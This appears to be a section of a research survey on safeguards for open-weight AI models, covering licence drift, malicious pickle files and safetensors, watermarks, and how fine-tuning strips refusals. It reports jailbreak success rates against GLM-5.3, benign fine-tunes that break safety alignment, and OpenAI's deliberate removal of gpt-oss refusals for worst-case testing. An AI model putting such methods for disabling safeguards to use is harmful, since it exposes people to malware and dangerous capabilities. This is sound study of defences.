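### What happens to licences in derivatives

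Laufer and colleagues used their family trees of models to compare the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In 14.98 percent of the pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. This is one form of licence drift, the loss or replacement of licence terms as people modify a model or build it into software.

Most of the changes followed a pattern. The researchers looked for the way of listing the twenty most common licences that had the most changes running from a licence higher on the list to one lower down. The best list fitted 84 percent of the changes. They estimate that if people had switched at random, no list would have fitted much more than half.

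Gemma's licence comes first in this ordering, followed by two Llama licences and two OpenRAIL licences. The licences at the end are mainly Creative Commons and open-source ones. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a new licence, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. Gemma's terms required people to give a copy of the agreement to anyone who received a derivative. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

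The 84 percent depends on an ordering that runs only roughly from restrictive to permissive, so it is not the share of changes that loosened a licence. Apache 2.0 comes before one of the OpenRAIL labels, and MIT comes before BLOOM's RAIL licence. A derivative that went from Apache 2.0 to that OpenRAIL label gained restrictions but still counts toward the 84 percent. So does one that went from the Llama 3.1 licence to the Llama 3.2 licence, a change that would make little difference to most users.

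The 15 percent figure can also understate how often derivatives of restricted models changed licence, because many parent models had open-source licences with no use restrictions to lose. For example, if a quarter of the parents had restrictions and all the changes happened among their derivatives, about 60 percent of those derivatives would have changed licence.

Putting a new licence label on a model doesn't necessarily remove the original licence's terms. RedMonk gives the example of models that people trained using Llama and then labelled as Apache-licensed. The uploaders can't give away rights they don't have, so Meta's restrictions may still apply. But the next user sees only the Apache label and has no reason to look for a list of forbidden uses.

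### From models to applications

In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues took 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They checked that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found 6,999 of the models in use across about 136,000 projects, and ran a scanner over the files to identify the projects' licences.

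Of the 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5 percent broke the researchers' compatibility rules. In 85 percent of these conflicts, or about 30 percent of all links, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one, such as MIT. Most of the other conflicts involved terms that prohibit commercial use.

Jewitt and colleagues also found that only 0.4 percent of applications that used models with machine-learning licences had a machine-learning licence themselves.

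These results differ so much from the 15 percent in the family trees partly because the studies compare different things. Someone who uploads a modified model is publishing another model and can easily keep the parent's licence, while an application developer is choosing a licence for code they wrote themselves. The denominators also differ, because the 35.5 percent is a share of all links, including those from models that had no restrictions to drop, and the 0.4 percent covers only models with machine-learning licences.

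The other 99.6 percent of applications did not necessarily break a licence. A typical program on GitHub fetches the model from Hugging Face when somebody runs the program, so the model isn't part of the program's own files. A developer who puts the MIT licence on that program is giving people permission to use the code, and may not be distributing the model. The sample RAIL licence requires people to pass on its terms only when they distribute the work.

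Jewitt and colleagues note that an application's code can have a different licence as long as the application includes the model's original terms. Showing that a developer breached a licence would require knowing whether the developer distributes the weights, what that licence requires, and whether the terms appear elsewhere, such as on a sign-up page.

Another of their results supports this caution. Among projects that used closed commercial models over the internet, 81.5 percent also had permissive licences. Those developers never had the weights, so they can hardly have meant to relicense them. People who publish code seem to choose MIT or Apache out of habit, whichever model they use.

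The number of conflicts also depends heavily on the rules used to identify them. The researchers found conflicts in only 3.2 percent of the links using a compatibility table from the European Commission, and in 1.1 percent using one from an earlier academic study. Both tables were made for ordinary software and don't cover restrictions on use, so these low figures aren't reassuring.

The 0.4 percent figure is still evidence of a practical problem. Very few developers seem to have included the model's licence next to their own. The scanner could recognise several licences in one project, so it would probably have detected the model's licence if many had included it. People who download one of these applications are therefore unlikely to learn from its files that some uses of the model are forbidden, whether or not the developer had a legal duty to tell them.

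### Missing licence texts

Passing on a RAIL licence means putting a text file in a folder. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined how often people do this for the simplest licences, using 4,077 Hugging Face models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. These permissive licences all require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and copyright notices.

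The researchers found that 95.8 percent of the models lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better. Seven of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face had both the text and a notice.

On GitHub, by contrast, 74.2 percent of 16,408 applications had both. GitHub projects conventionally have a separate licence file, while most Hugging Face uploaders only name a licence among the labels at the top of the model card. If Hugging Face automatically added the full text whenever someone chose a licence label, most of this gap could disappear without any change in people's attitudes.

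Jewitt and colleagues then looked at the few models with complete paperwork. These models had 2,104 links to applications, and the application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of those links, or 5.75 percent. An application that merely downloads a model may have no duty to include the notice.

The legal effect of a missing licence text is uncertain. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they aren't lawyers, argue that it leaves people unsure what they have permission to do. A court might well accept the MIT label as permission from the model's owner. Either way, people downstream can't copy a notice that the first uploader never provided.

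MIT, Apache and BSD contain no safety terms, so the audit doesn't directly measure how often people pass on use restrictions. A company that has written its own licence has more reason to include the text than someone who picks MIT from a list. Still, the MIT licence is under 200 words and requires very little. If most uploaders leave it out, there is little reason to expect uploaders to reliably include a much longer RAIL licence through five or ten derivatives.

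### Detecting a forbidden use and suing over it

The person harmed by a forbidden use usually can't enforce the licence. If someone uses a RAIL model to make a fake sexual image of a woman, she may have other legal claims, but she isn't a party to the agreement between the model's owner and its user. Contractor and colleagues explain that the owner of the rights, or someone the owner appoints, is responsible for enforcing the licence.

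To enforce a licence, a model's owner first has to find out that someone has broken it. McDuff and colleagues note that code scanners may show that a project uses a model, but are less able to show what people do with it. If a harmful image appears in public, the owner still has to work out which model produced it. Hidden marks in a model's output, or a distinctive response trained into the model, may eventually help, but McDuff and colleagues say that workable methods are lacking.

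To enforce a licence, the owner must identify the user, show that the licence applied to them, and pay for a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues admit that an independent developer would have trouble enforcing a licence against a large corporation. They suggest that communities could publish lists of violations and find lawyers willing to work for free.

In 2025, McDuff and colleagues described clauses that restrict what someone may do with a model as untested in court. Rulings on open-source licences offer some encouragement. Jewitt and colleagues cite the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* as an example of a court enforcing such a licence's conditions, and in 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecommunications company Orange for violating the GPL. But the GPL's conditions concern how people share software, not what they use it for. The legal scholars Peter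 Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile.

It is also unclear how copyright applies to AI models. If a court decided that copyright didn't protect a model's weights, the owner would have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who have agreed to the contract. Licence drift would then make the original terms harder to enforce, because someone who downloaded a derivative labelled Apache, with no trace of those terms, could argue that they had never agreed to them.

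Contractor and colleagues hope that many companies will comply without being sued. Companies often have lawyers review the licences of the software they use, and a large one has money and a reputation to lose. This is plausible, but they give no data on how often legal departments have rejected a model or changed a product because of a use clause. The GitHub audits can't provide this data because they cover only public code.

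A licence restriction might not change what a company does, even if its lawyers are careful. Suppose a firm wants to build a tool that gives medical advice, and its lawyers find that the model's licence forbids this. The firm could drop the idea, or it could build the same tool with an equally good model that has an Apache licence. Switching becomes easier as more good models are released without restrictions.

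A use clause has the most influence over people who read licences, can be traced, and have something to lose. An anonymous hobbyist making sexual images of a classmate has little to fear from one. The clause may still help indirectly, for example by giving a hub a reason to remove a derivative or by telling honest users what the developer considers wrong.

### Nvidia's guardrail clause

Most use clauses concern what people do with a model, but Nvidia also tried to stop users from removing a model's safeguards. Its Open Model License Agreement, updated in October 2025, automatically ended users' rights if they disabled or weakened a safety guardrail without a "substantially similar" replacement suited to their purpose (NVIDIA, 2025). A separate section required users to follow the company's terms on trustworthy AI.

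The clause could plausibly have applied to someone who fine-tuned a model to stop refusing harmful requests, but the agreement didn't specify whether refusals learned in training counted as a guardrail, or how similar a replacement guardrail had to be. Nvidia would also have had to find the people responsible, which is usually difficult, although those who advertise such models on a public hub are easier to find than private users.

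In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a separate licence with almost the same name, the Open Model Agreement. It omits the guardrail clause and the terms on trustworthy AI. It applies only to works that NVIDIA releases under it, so the guardrail clause can still bind people who use models under the earlier licence. People who redistribute a model under the new licence have to include the licence and keep the model's copyright notices, but they don't have to keep the model's safeguards.

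## File formats and software defaults

A software default, which is what a program does unless the user changes a setting, affects even people who never think about safety, whereas a licence can influence only people who know about it. Hugging Face and its partners used defaults to change the file format people use to share models, so that opening a model would no longer expose anyone to malware. Researchers have tracked this change file by file.

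### How a model file can run hidden code

Developers share a model by saving it as a file, which others download and load into memory. Most developers work in the programming language Python, and for years many of them used its built-in pickle format, often through PyTorch, a popular library for building models. Pickle can store almost any Python object by recording instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out those instructions when somebody loads the file.

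Those instructions can include calls to functions that have nothing to do with the model. An attacker can therefore take a working model and add code that steals passwords or gives the attacker control of the victim's computer. The code runs as soon as the victim loads the file. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, however, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* described it as well known in computer security but not in machine learning.

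Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions for the loading program to carry out.

Because of this restriction, a safetensors file can't store the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together) or the state of an unfinished training run. The user's software has to get these from somewhere else. For an ordinary language model this is rarely a problem, because the common libraries already contain the architecture.

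Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the new format's software. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found smaller faults, such as missing checks on file contents, which the developers fixed.

### How safetensors spread

For *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), Casey, Damian and colleagues retrieved a list of 996,939 model repositories, the folders that hold models on Hugging Face, in August 2024. They traced the history of only 1,032 of them. All 1,032 predated safetensors, contained a model file, and had changed during 2024. The results therefore describe older models that people were still maintaining, and can't show which format people chose for new ones.

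The first safetensors files appeared in these repositories six days after the format's release, but one person, who had also worked on safetensors, added them all. Adoption picked up in 2023 and continued in 2024, though PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common.

Few owners converted their models themselves. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7 percent came from Hugging Face's automatic converter. Anyone can give the converter the address of a public PyTorch model, even someone else's. It makes a safetensors copy and asks the owner to add it. The figures imply that about 400 of the 1,032 repositories, or nearly two fifths, adopted the format this way. Of these, 98.7 percent also kept the old file.

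The converter was much less successful across the whole hub, where owners had accepted 13.9 percent of its requests and 83.5 percent were still open. Hugging Face staff accepted 93 percent of the requests they received. Many of the other requests probably went to people who had abandoned their models or saw no reason to act on a stranger's suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024.

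The researchers looked for developers' reasons in the few requests that had attracted a discussion, and in 418 posts and code changes on Hugging Face, GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Some developers worried about pickle's dangers. Others cared more about speed, and one wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" because safetensors files loaded much faster. Those who hesitated mostly wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and a few people did report corrupted files or worse results after conversion. Casey and colleagues didn't count how many developers gave each reason, so it's unclear which was most common.

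Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading and running models, already chose the safetensors file when a repository had both formats and the user had installed the safetensors software. Hugging Face then planned to install that software automatically and, a few months later, to save new models as safetensors by default.

Until that last step, even people who wanted to use the safer format could fail to do so. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why does Hugging Face's push_to_hub convert saved models to .bin*, a user described saving a model as safetensors files, which the upload function then converted to the older .bin format.

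Hugging Face later removed the choice. Version 5 of Transformers, which it began releasing in December 2025, can't save models in the pickle format. By then people and automated systems were installing the library more than 3 million times a day, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025). The removal broke the export function of LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning tool that still passed the old setting to Transformers. The developer alm0stsurely explains in *The Breaking Change* (2026) that a short check of the version number fixed the problem.

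Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) described safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's hub and others. Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, and the two teams are working on using safetensors within PyTorch.

### The pickle files that remain

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. Of their 22,834 model files, 59 percent were in formats the researchers considered unsafe. This broad category includes formats such as NumPy and ONNX, where an attack may need the victim to run an extra script. Pickle and the formats built directly on it accounted for about 38 percent of the files.

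An unsafe format makes an attack possible, but few of the files contained one. The researchers monitored 12,973 files as they loaded and found 14 that were deliberately malicious, or about one in 930. Nine opened a connection that would let an outsider control the computer. The other five did little harm, such as listing the files in a folder, and looked like experiments with the technique. But one malicious file is enough to compromise a company's network, so even a low rate is a risk for a firm that downloads hundreds of models.

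Pickle was still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues looked at the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 44.9 percent contained pickle files, and 21 percent offered the model in no other format. The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising and had reached 2.1 billion, but about 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also had a safetensors version. Transformers loads the safetensors file by default in such cases, so many of these users probably never opened the pickle file. The other 400 million or so monthly downloads are more worrying because those models came only as pickle files. These counts identify formats by file extension, which is a good but imperfect guide.

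Pickle files can also reappear when somebody modifies a model. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of all three that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Training software can save such a file automatically, so the people who made the fine-tunes probably didn't choose to add it.

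PyTorch has tried to make the remaining files less dangerous. Its restricted loader opens a pickle file but allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that this loader would become the default, and it did in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested the approved list against 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 15.4 percent contained a model the loader would refuse to open.

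Some of those refusals affect widely used models. Flair, a library for analysing text, has a model with over a million downloads that needs functions missing from PyTorch's list. Flair's maintainers therefore turned the restriction off in their library, so people who load the model through Flair lose the protection without choosing to. Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that reads a library's source code and works out which functions its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and opened 79.8 percent of 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model but opened only 62 percent of the harmless ones.

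### Why this norm spread

Speed probably did more to win over the people who write libraries than the people who own models, and it probably kept users from complaining when the libraries changed. EleutherAI announced that loading was around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, which could appeal even to a developer who cared nothing about security. Although the format was fast from the beginning, hardly any of the owners in the adoption study converted their models by hand.

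Owners left five out of six of the converter's requests open, even though accepting one takes far less work than writing a model card, so the ease of switching doesn't explain much by itself either. The burden on users seems to matter more for whether people keep a protection. Transformers users could accept safetensors without changing how they worked, but PyTorch's restriction would have cut Flair's users off from their models, and Flair's maintainers turned it off.

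Software defaults probably explain most of the shift from pickle to safetensors. In the adoption study, most of the safetensors files that didn't come from the converter date from after November 2023, about when Transformers began saving in that format. There were only about 18 such changes, so this is weak evidence. A comparison between libraries is more persuasive. Safetensors was available to everyone, but pickle survived in libraries that had kept it as their default, such as Flair and the Ultralytics software for image recognition. But some of these libraries save whole Python objects, which safetensors can't hold, so switching would have been harder for them. Nobody has run an experiment that changes only the default.

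Defaults work especially well for file formats because software can save a model's weights in a safer format without any input from the uploader. Training tools that automatically write model cards, by contrast, have to leave the limitations section blank.

The uploader chooses the format, but the person who downloads the model is the one who could get malware. This may be part of the reason so many uploaders ignored the converter. Hugging Face had a stronger motive, since an outbreak of malware would drive people away from its hub, and it controlled the library's default. Once the default was in place, users had no reason to oppose it, since it protected them from being hacked, though somebody might turn off a protection to get a model working, as Flair's maintainers did.

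A default that protects other people doesn't have this advantage. If a program refuses to make a sexual image of a user's classmate, the classmate benefits, but the user doesn't get the picture. A safe file format doesn't help here because it doesn't affect what the model will do, and a safetensors file can hold a model made for abuse.

### Safety checkers and watermarks in image generators

Stable Diffusion's developers released it with a use-restricting licence and a safety checker, a separate model that examines each finished image. The checker turns the image into a list of numbers representing its content and compares this with similar lists for a fixed set of sexual concepts. If the match is close enough, the software returns a black image.

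The safety checker runs after the image model and isn't part of its weights, so anyone who builds an application can leave it out without making the model work any worse. Some people had a legitimate reason to do so, because the checker sometimes blacked out innocent pictures, while others wanted the sexual images it blocked.

Nobody seems to have counted how many applications kept Stable Diffusion's checker. The nearest figure comes from an audit of Hugging Face Spaces, which are demos that run a model in the browser. Only 3 percent of them checked their output, but that figure doesn't separate developers who removed a checker from those who never had one.

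There is better evidence on watermarks, which can help people recognise AI-generated images. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one of them an obvious deepfake, usually of a politician. Then they read the documentation, inspected any available code, and ran the images through a metadata reader and the detection tools they could find.

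Nineteen of the 50 generators added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. The most common method was a note in the file's metadata, which is easy to delete and which social media sites often remove. Only eight generators used an invisible watermark, a slight change to the image's pixels that software can detect.

Companies that ran their own models marked images far more often than those that used someone else's:

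| Type of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website using another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 |
| Model page or Space on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or website that didn't disclose its model | 15 | 3 |

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose open models powered many of these services, use an open-source watermarking tool with some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found its watermark in six apps and Spaces whose operators didn't mention it. Those operators may simply have left the software as it was. The watermark was missing from many other services built on the same companies' models. All five popular open models that the researchers ran directly from their Hugging Face pages produced unmarked images.

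These results don't prove that downstream developers deliberately removed the watermarks. Most of the marking methods work after the model has made the image, so the watermark often doesn't come with the weights, and a developer who downloads them and runs them with different software may never have had it. The researchers could also have missed watermarks that have no public detector.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine generators put a label on the image, but five of these let users remove it by ticking a box or paying. Several small companies were in effect selling the removal of a safety measure, which suggests that some users don't want the labels, whereas it is hard to imagine anyone paying extra for a model file that might contain malware.

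The large companies' better record also fits this explanation. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many of them run social networks or search engines and have their own reasons to identify AI images, such as keeping them out of training data for future models. The study came before the European Union's legal duty to mark such images took effect, so companies were mostly marking them by choice. Watermarks were common among companies that benefited from adding them, but most developers left them out when they mainly helped strangers who might see the images later.

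The comparison with safetensors doesn't isolate the effect of who benefits, because the two kinds of default also differ in other ways. A checker makes mistakes and takes extra computing time, and a visible label spoils a picture even for someone who doesn't want to deceive anyone. Open developers could still make their watermarks harder to lose. Researchers, including some at Meta, have developed methods that add the mark while the model generates the image. Since a handful of companies supply most of the models behind these services, Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that building robust watermarks into those models would reverse the default. App developers would then have to work to remove a watermark, whereas many now have to work to add one.

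## Safeguards trained into the model itself

An application developer can leave out a safety checker that runs after the model, but nobody can run a model without its weights. Model developers who want a safeguard to reach every copy therefore try to build it into the weights. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

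Refusal training comes late in a language model's development. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and picks up facts on subjects from cookery to virology. The developer then trains it on sample conversations, including some in which the right answer is to decline, or rewards it for declining. This second stage is shorter than the first and mostly affects how the model uses its knowledge. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have learned the chemistry from textbooks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

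Data filtering removes material before training begins. If the relevant papers are left out, the model doesn't learn their contents and doesn't have to be trained to withhold them. But the developer has to decide what to remove before paying for a long training run, and some of the same papers would help a doctor or a vaccine researcher.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can remove refusals and similar safeguards much more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, though many users lack the skill or the motive.

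### GLM-5.3

How much this matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced the language model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

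At the end of September, the American AI company Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic runs Claude on servers it controls, where it can add filters outside the model, so the comparison may partly reflect the advantage of keeping weights private.

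Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that GLM-5.3 also wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after the researchers removed its restrictions. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, counts 50 successful attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to release only to selected security teams. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well on this test.

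Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits when an open competitor looks reckless. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar view of the model's abilities, and Fasano and colleagues cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had described the previous version's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

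It is less clear how much harm the release did. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as noting that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

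### Fine-tunes that become less safe by accident

People who fine-tune a model for harmless work can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that refusal training changed, and the new examples usually contain no refusals.

*SafeCOMM* (2025) examined this with data about telecommunications, a subject that seems unlikely to make a chatbot dangerous. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on three telecom datasets, gave the results harmful prompts, and compared them with the original base model, which had no safety training. At each point in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers measured how far the two models' probabilities differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

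D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P and Q are the two models' probabilities for each token x, and D is zero when the models agree exactly. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly, so what remained of the safety training mostly affected how an answer began. A model could start by refusing and then go on to help.

All three datasets made the model less safe, though by different amounts. The researchers also tested a repair method, SafeMERGE, which brought the model's behaviour back close to that of the original chat model. People who accidentally make a model less safe by fine-tuning it can therefore sometimes repair the damage, if they know about it.

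A model can also lose its refusals while still recognising harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take spoken input, using four harmless datasets. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, from single digits to as high as 87.12 percent. The models still showed internal signs of detecting harmful requests, but the refusals no longer followed. The 87 percent figure is a worst case because the researchers chose the harmless recordings that most resembled harmful ones, which someone fine-tuning a model to transcribe meetings wouldn't normally do.

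Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model turns out to be. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models, made from two base models and two datasets. Models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the order of the training examples, among other things, got different safety scores. Scores also varied with the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer. A good score from a single test may therefore be luck, and another person who follows the same recipe may end up with a less safe model.

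These are all laboratory fine-tunes. *Safety Direction Adapter* came closer to ordinary practice by measuring the loss of safety in models that people had published on Hugging Face, nine in a small Llama family and five in a small Qwen one. But the researchers chose the models by hand to cover a range of methods and tasks, and deliberately included some built to be unsafe. The sample is useful for its intended purpose of testing a repair tool, but it can't show how often an ordinary fine-tune loses its parent model's refusals.

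Nobody seems to have run the same safety tests on a random sample of community fine-tunes and their parent models. Doing so would take fairly little compute for small models, and it would show whether the problem seen in the laboratory is common or occasional. For now, the evidence shows only that a derivative can lose refusals without anyone intending it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's original training makes it harder to teach the model that knowledge later. They trained models from scratch with and without certain biology texts, then tried to teach the missing material to the models that hadn't seen it.

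The researchers targeted proxy knowledge instead of real instructions for biological weapons. This is their term for facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are harmless by themselves but overlap with what a weapons maker would need. The researchers measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small language model then read the rest and estimated whether each was really about the dangerous subjects, so that an ordinary article mentioning pathogens could stay. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

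O'Brien and colleagues also tried a blunter version without the second stage. It removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the main training set. They preferred to remove too much because a few missed papers might be enough for the model to learn what they wanted to keep from it.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25 percent. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

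O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. They acknowledge that these tests might miss subtler damage, since the filter removed a lot of text.

They then fine-tuned the models on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of examples. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps.

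In absolute terms, an attack of 10,000 steps is small. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand.

The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on. WMDP reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous texts should be harder to collect than harmless stand-ins. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need. Other attacks might also work better than the ones the researchers tried.

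Another of their experiments may matter more to an open community. They fine-tuned the same models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for harmless use, and the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects didn't change. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia alone soon made circuit breaking ineffective. That method trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. Filtering could therefore keep hobbyists from removing a safeguard by accident, because teaching a model to write poetry doesn't teach it virology.

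### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Their filtered models did well when given each question together with the abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

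O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a good answer for a question about a single fact, but a weaker one for a novice who can find forty papers and can't understand them, particularly if the model can search the web by itself and explain how the papers fit together.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, even after refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because technical facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone or go along with a bad request. If they are right, filtering could help prevent misuse for biological weapons but would do little to prevent harassment.

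Knowledge that helps with cyberattacks would be difficult to filter out because much of it is also used in ordinary programming and security work. Z.ai was also deliberately training GLM-5.3 to be good at finding flaws, so it wouldn't filter out that ability.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were research models, weaker than other open models of their size and not trained to hold conversations. A smaller experiment by another group, with models of up to 500 million weights, also found that filtering made unwanted abilities harder to restore. Neither study tested a competitive model. Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

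OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight language models, and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount of this data. The two did about equally well on biology.

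This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because training a model on half as many biology papers is very different from training it on none about a particular subject. But a developer who says "we filtered the data" may be describing filtering that had no visible effect, so anyone choosing a model for its safety would need to see a test of what it failed to learn.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

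Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, developers of open models had mostly estimated risk by counting how often the finished model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues thought this measured the wrong thing, since a determined attacker would modify the model first. They tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that such an attacker could make.

OpenAI's researchers imagined someone who had expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist datasets and on searching the web, and the hacking version on security competition puzzles. OpenAI kept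 both versions private.

The modified model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was about level with o3 on average across four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, and about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The hacking version hardly improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from poor planning and mishandled tools. Without hints, neither the hacking version nor o3 solved any of the simulated networks.

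According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even after this training, the larger model didn't reach the level OpenAI calls High. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI released both gpt-oss models.

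The test is valuable because it assumes that the refusals will fail. OpenAI could publish the weights knowing roughly what the model could do without its safety training, and hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have since appeared. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the results itself. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data were limited and that a better attack might get more out of the model. They didn't give the competing models the same treatment, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

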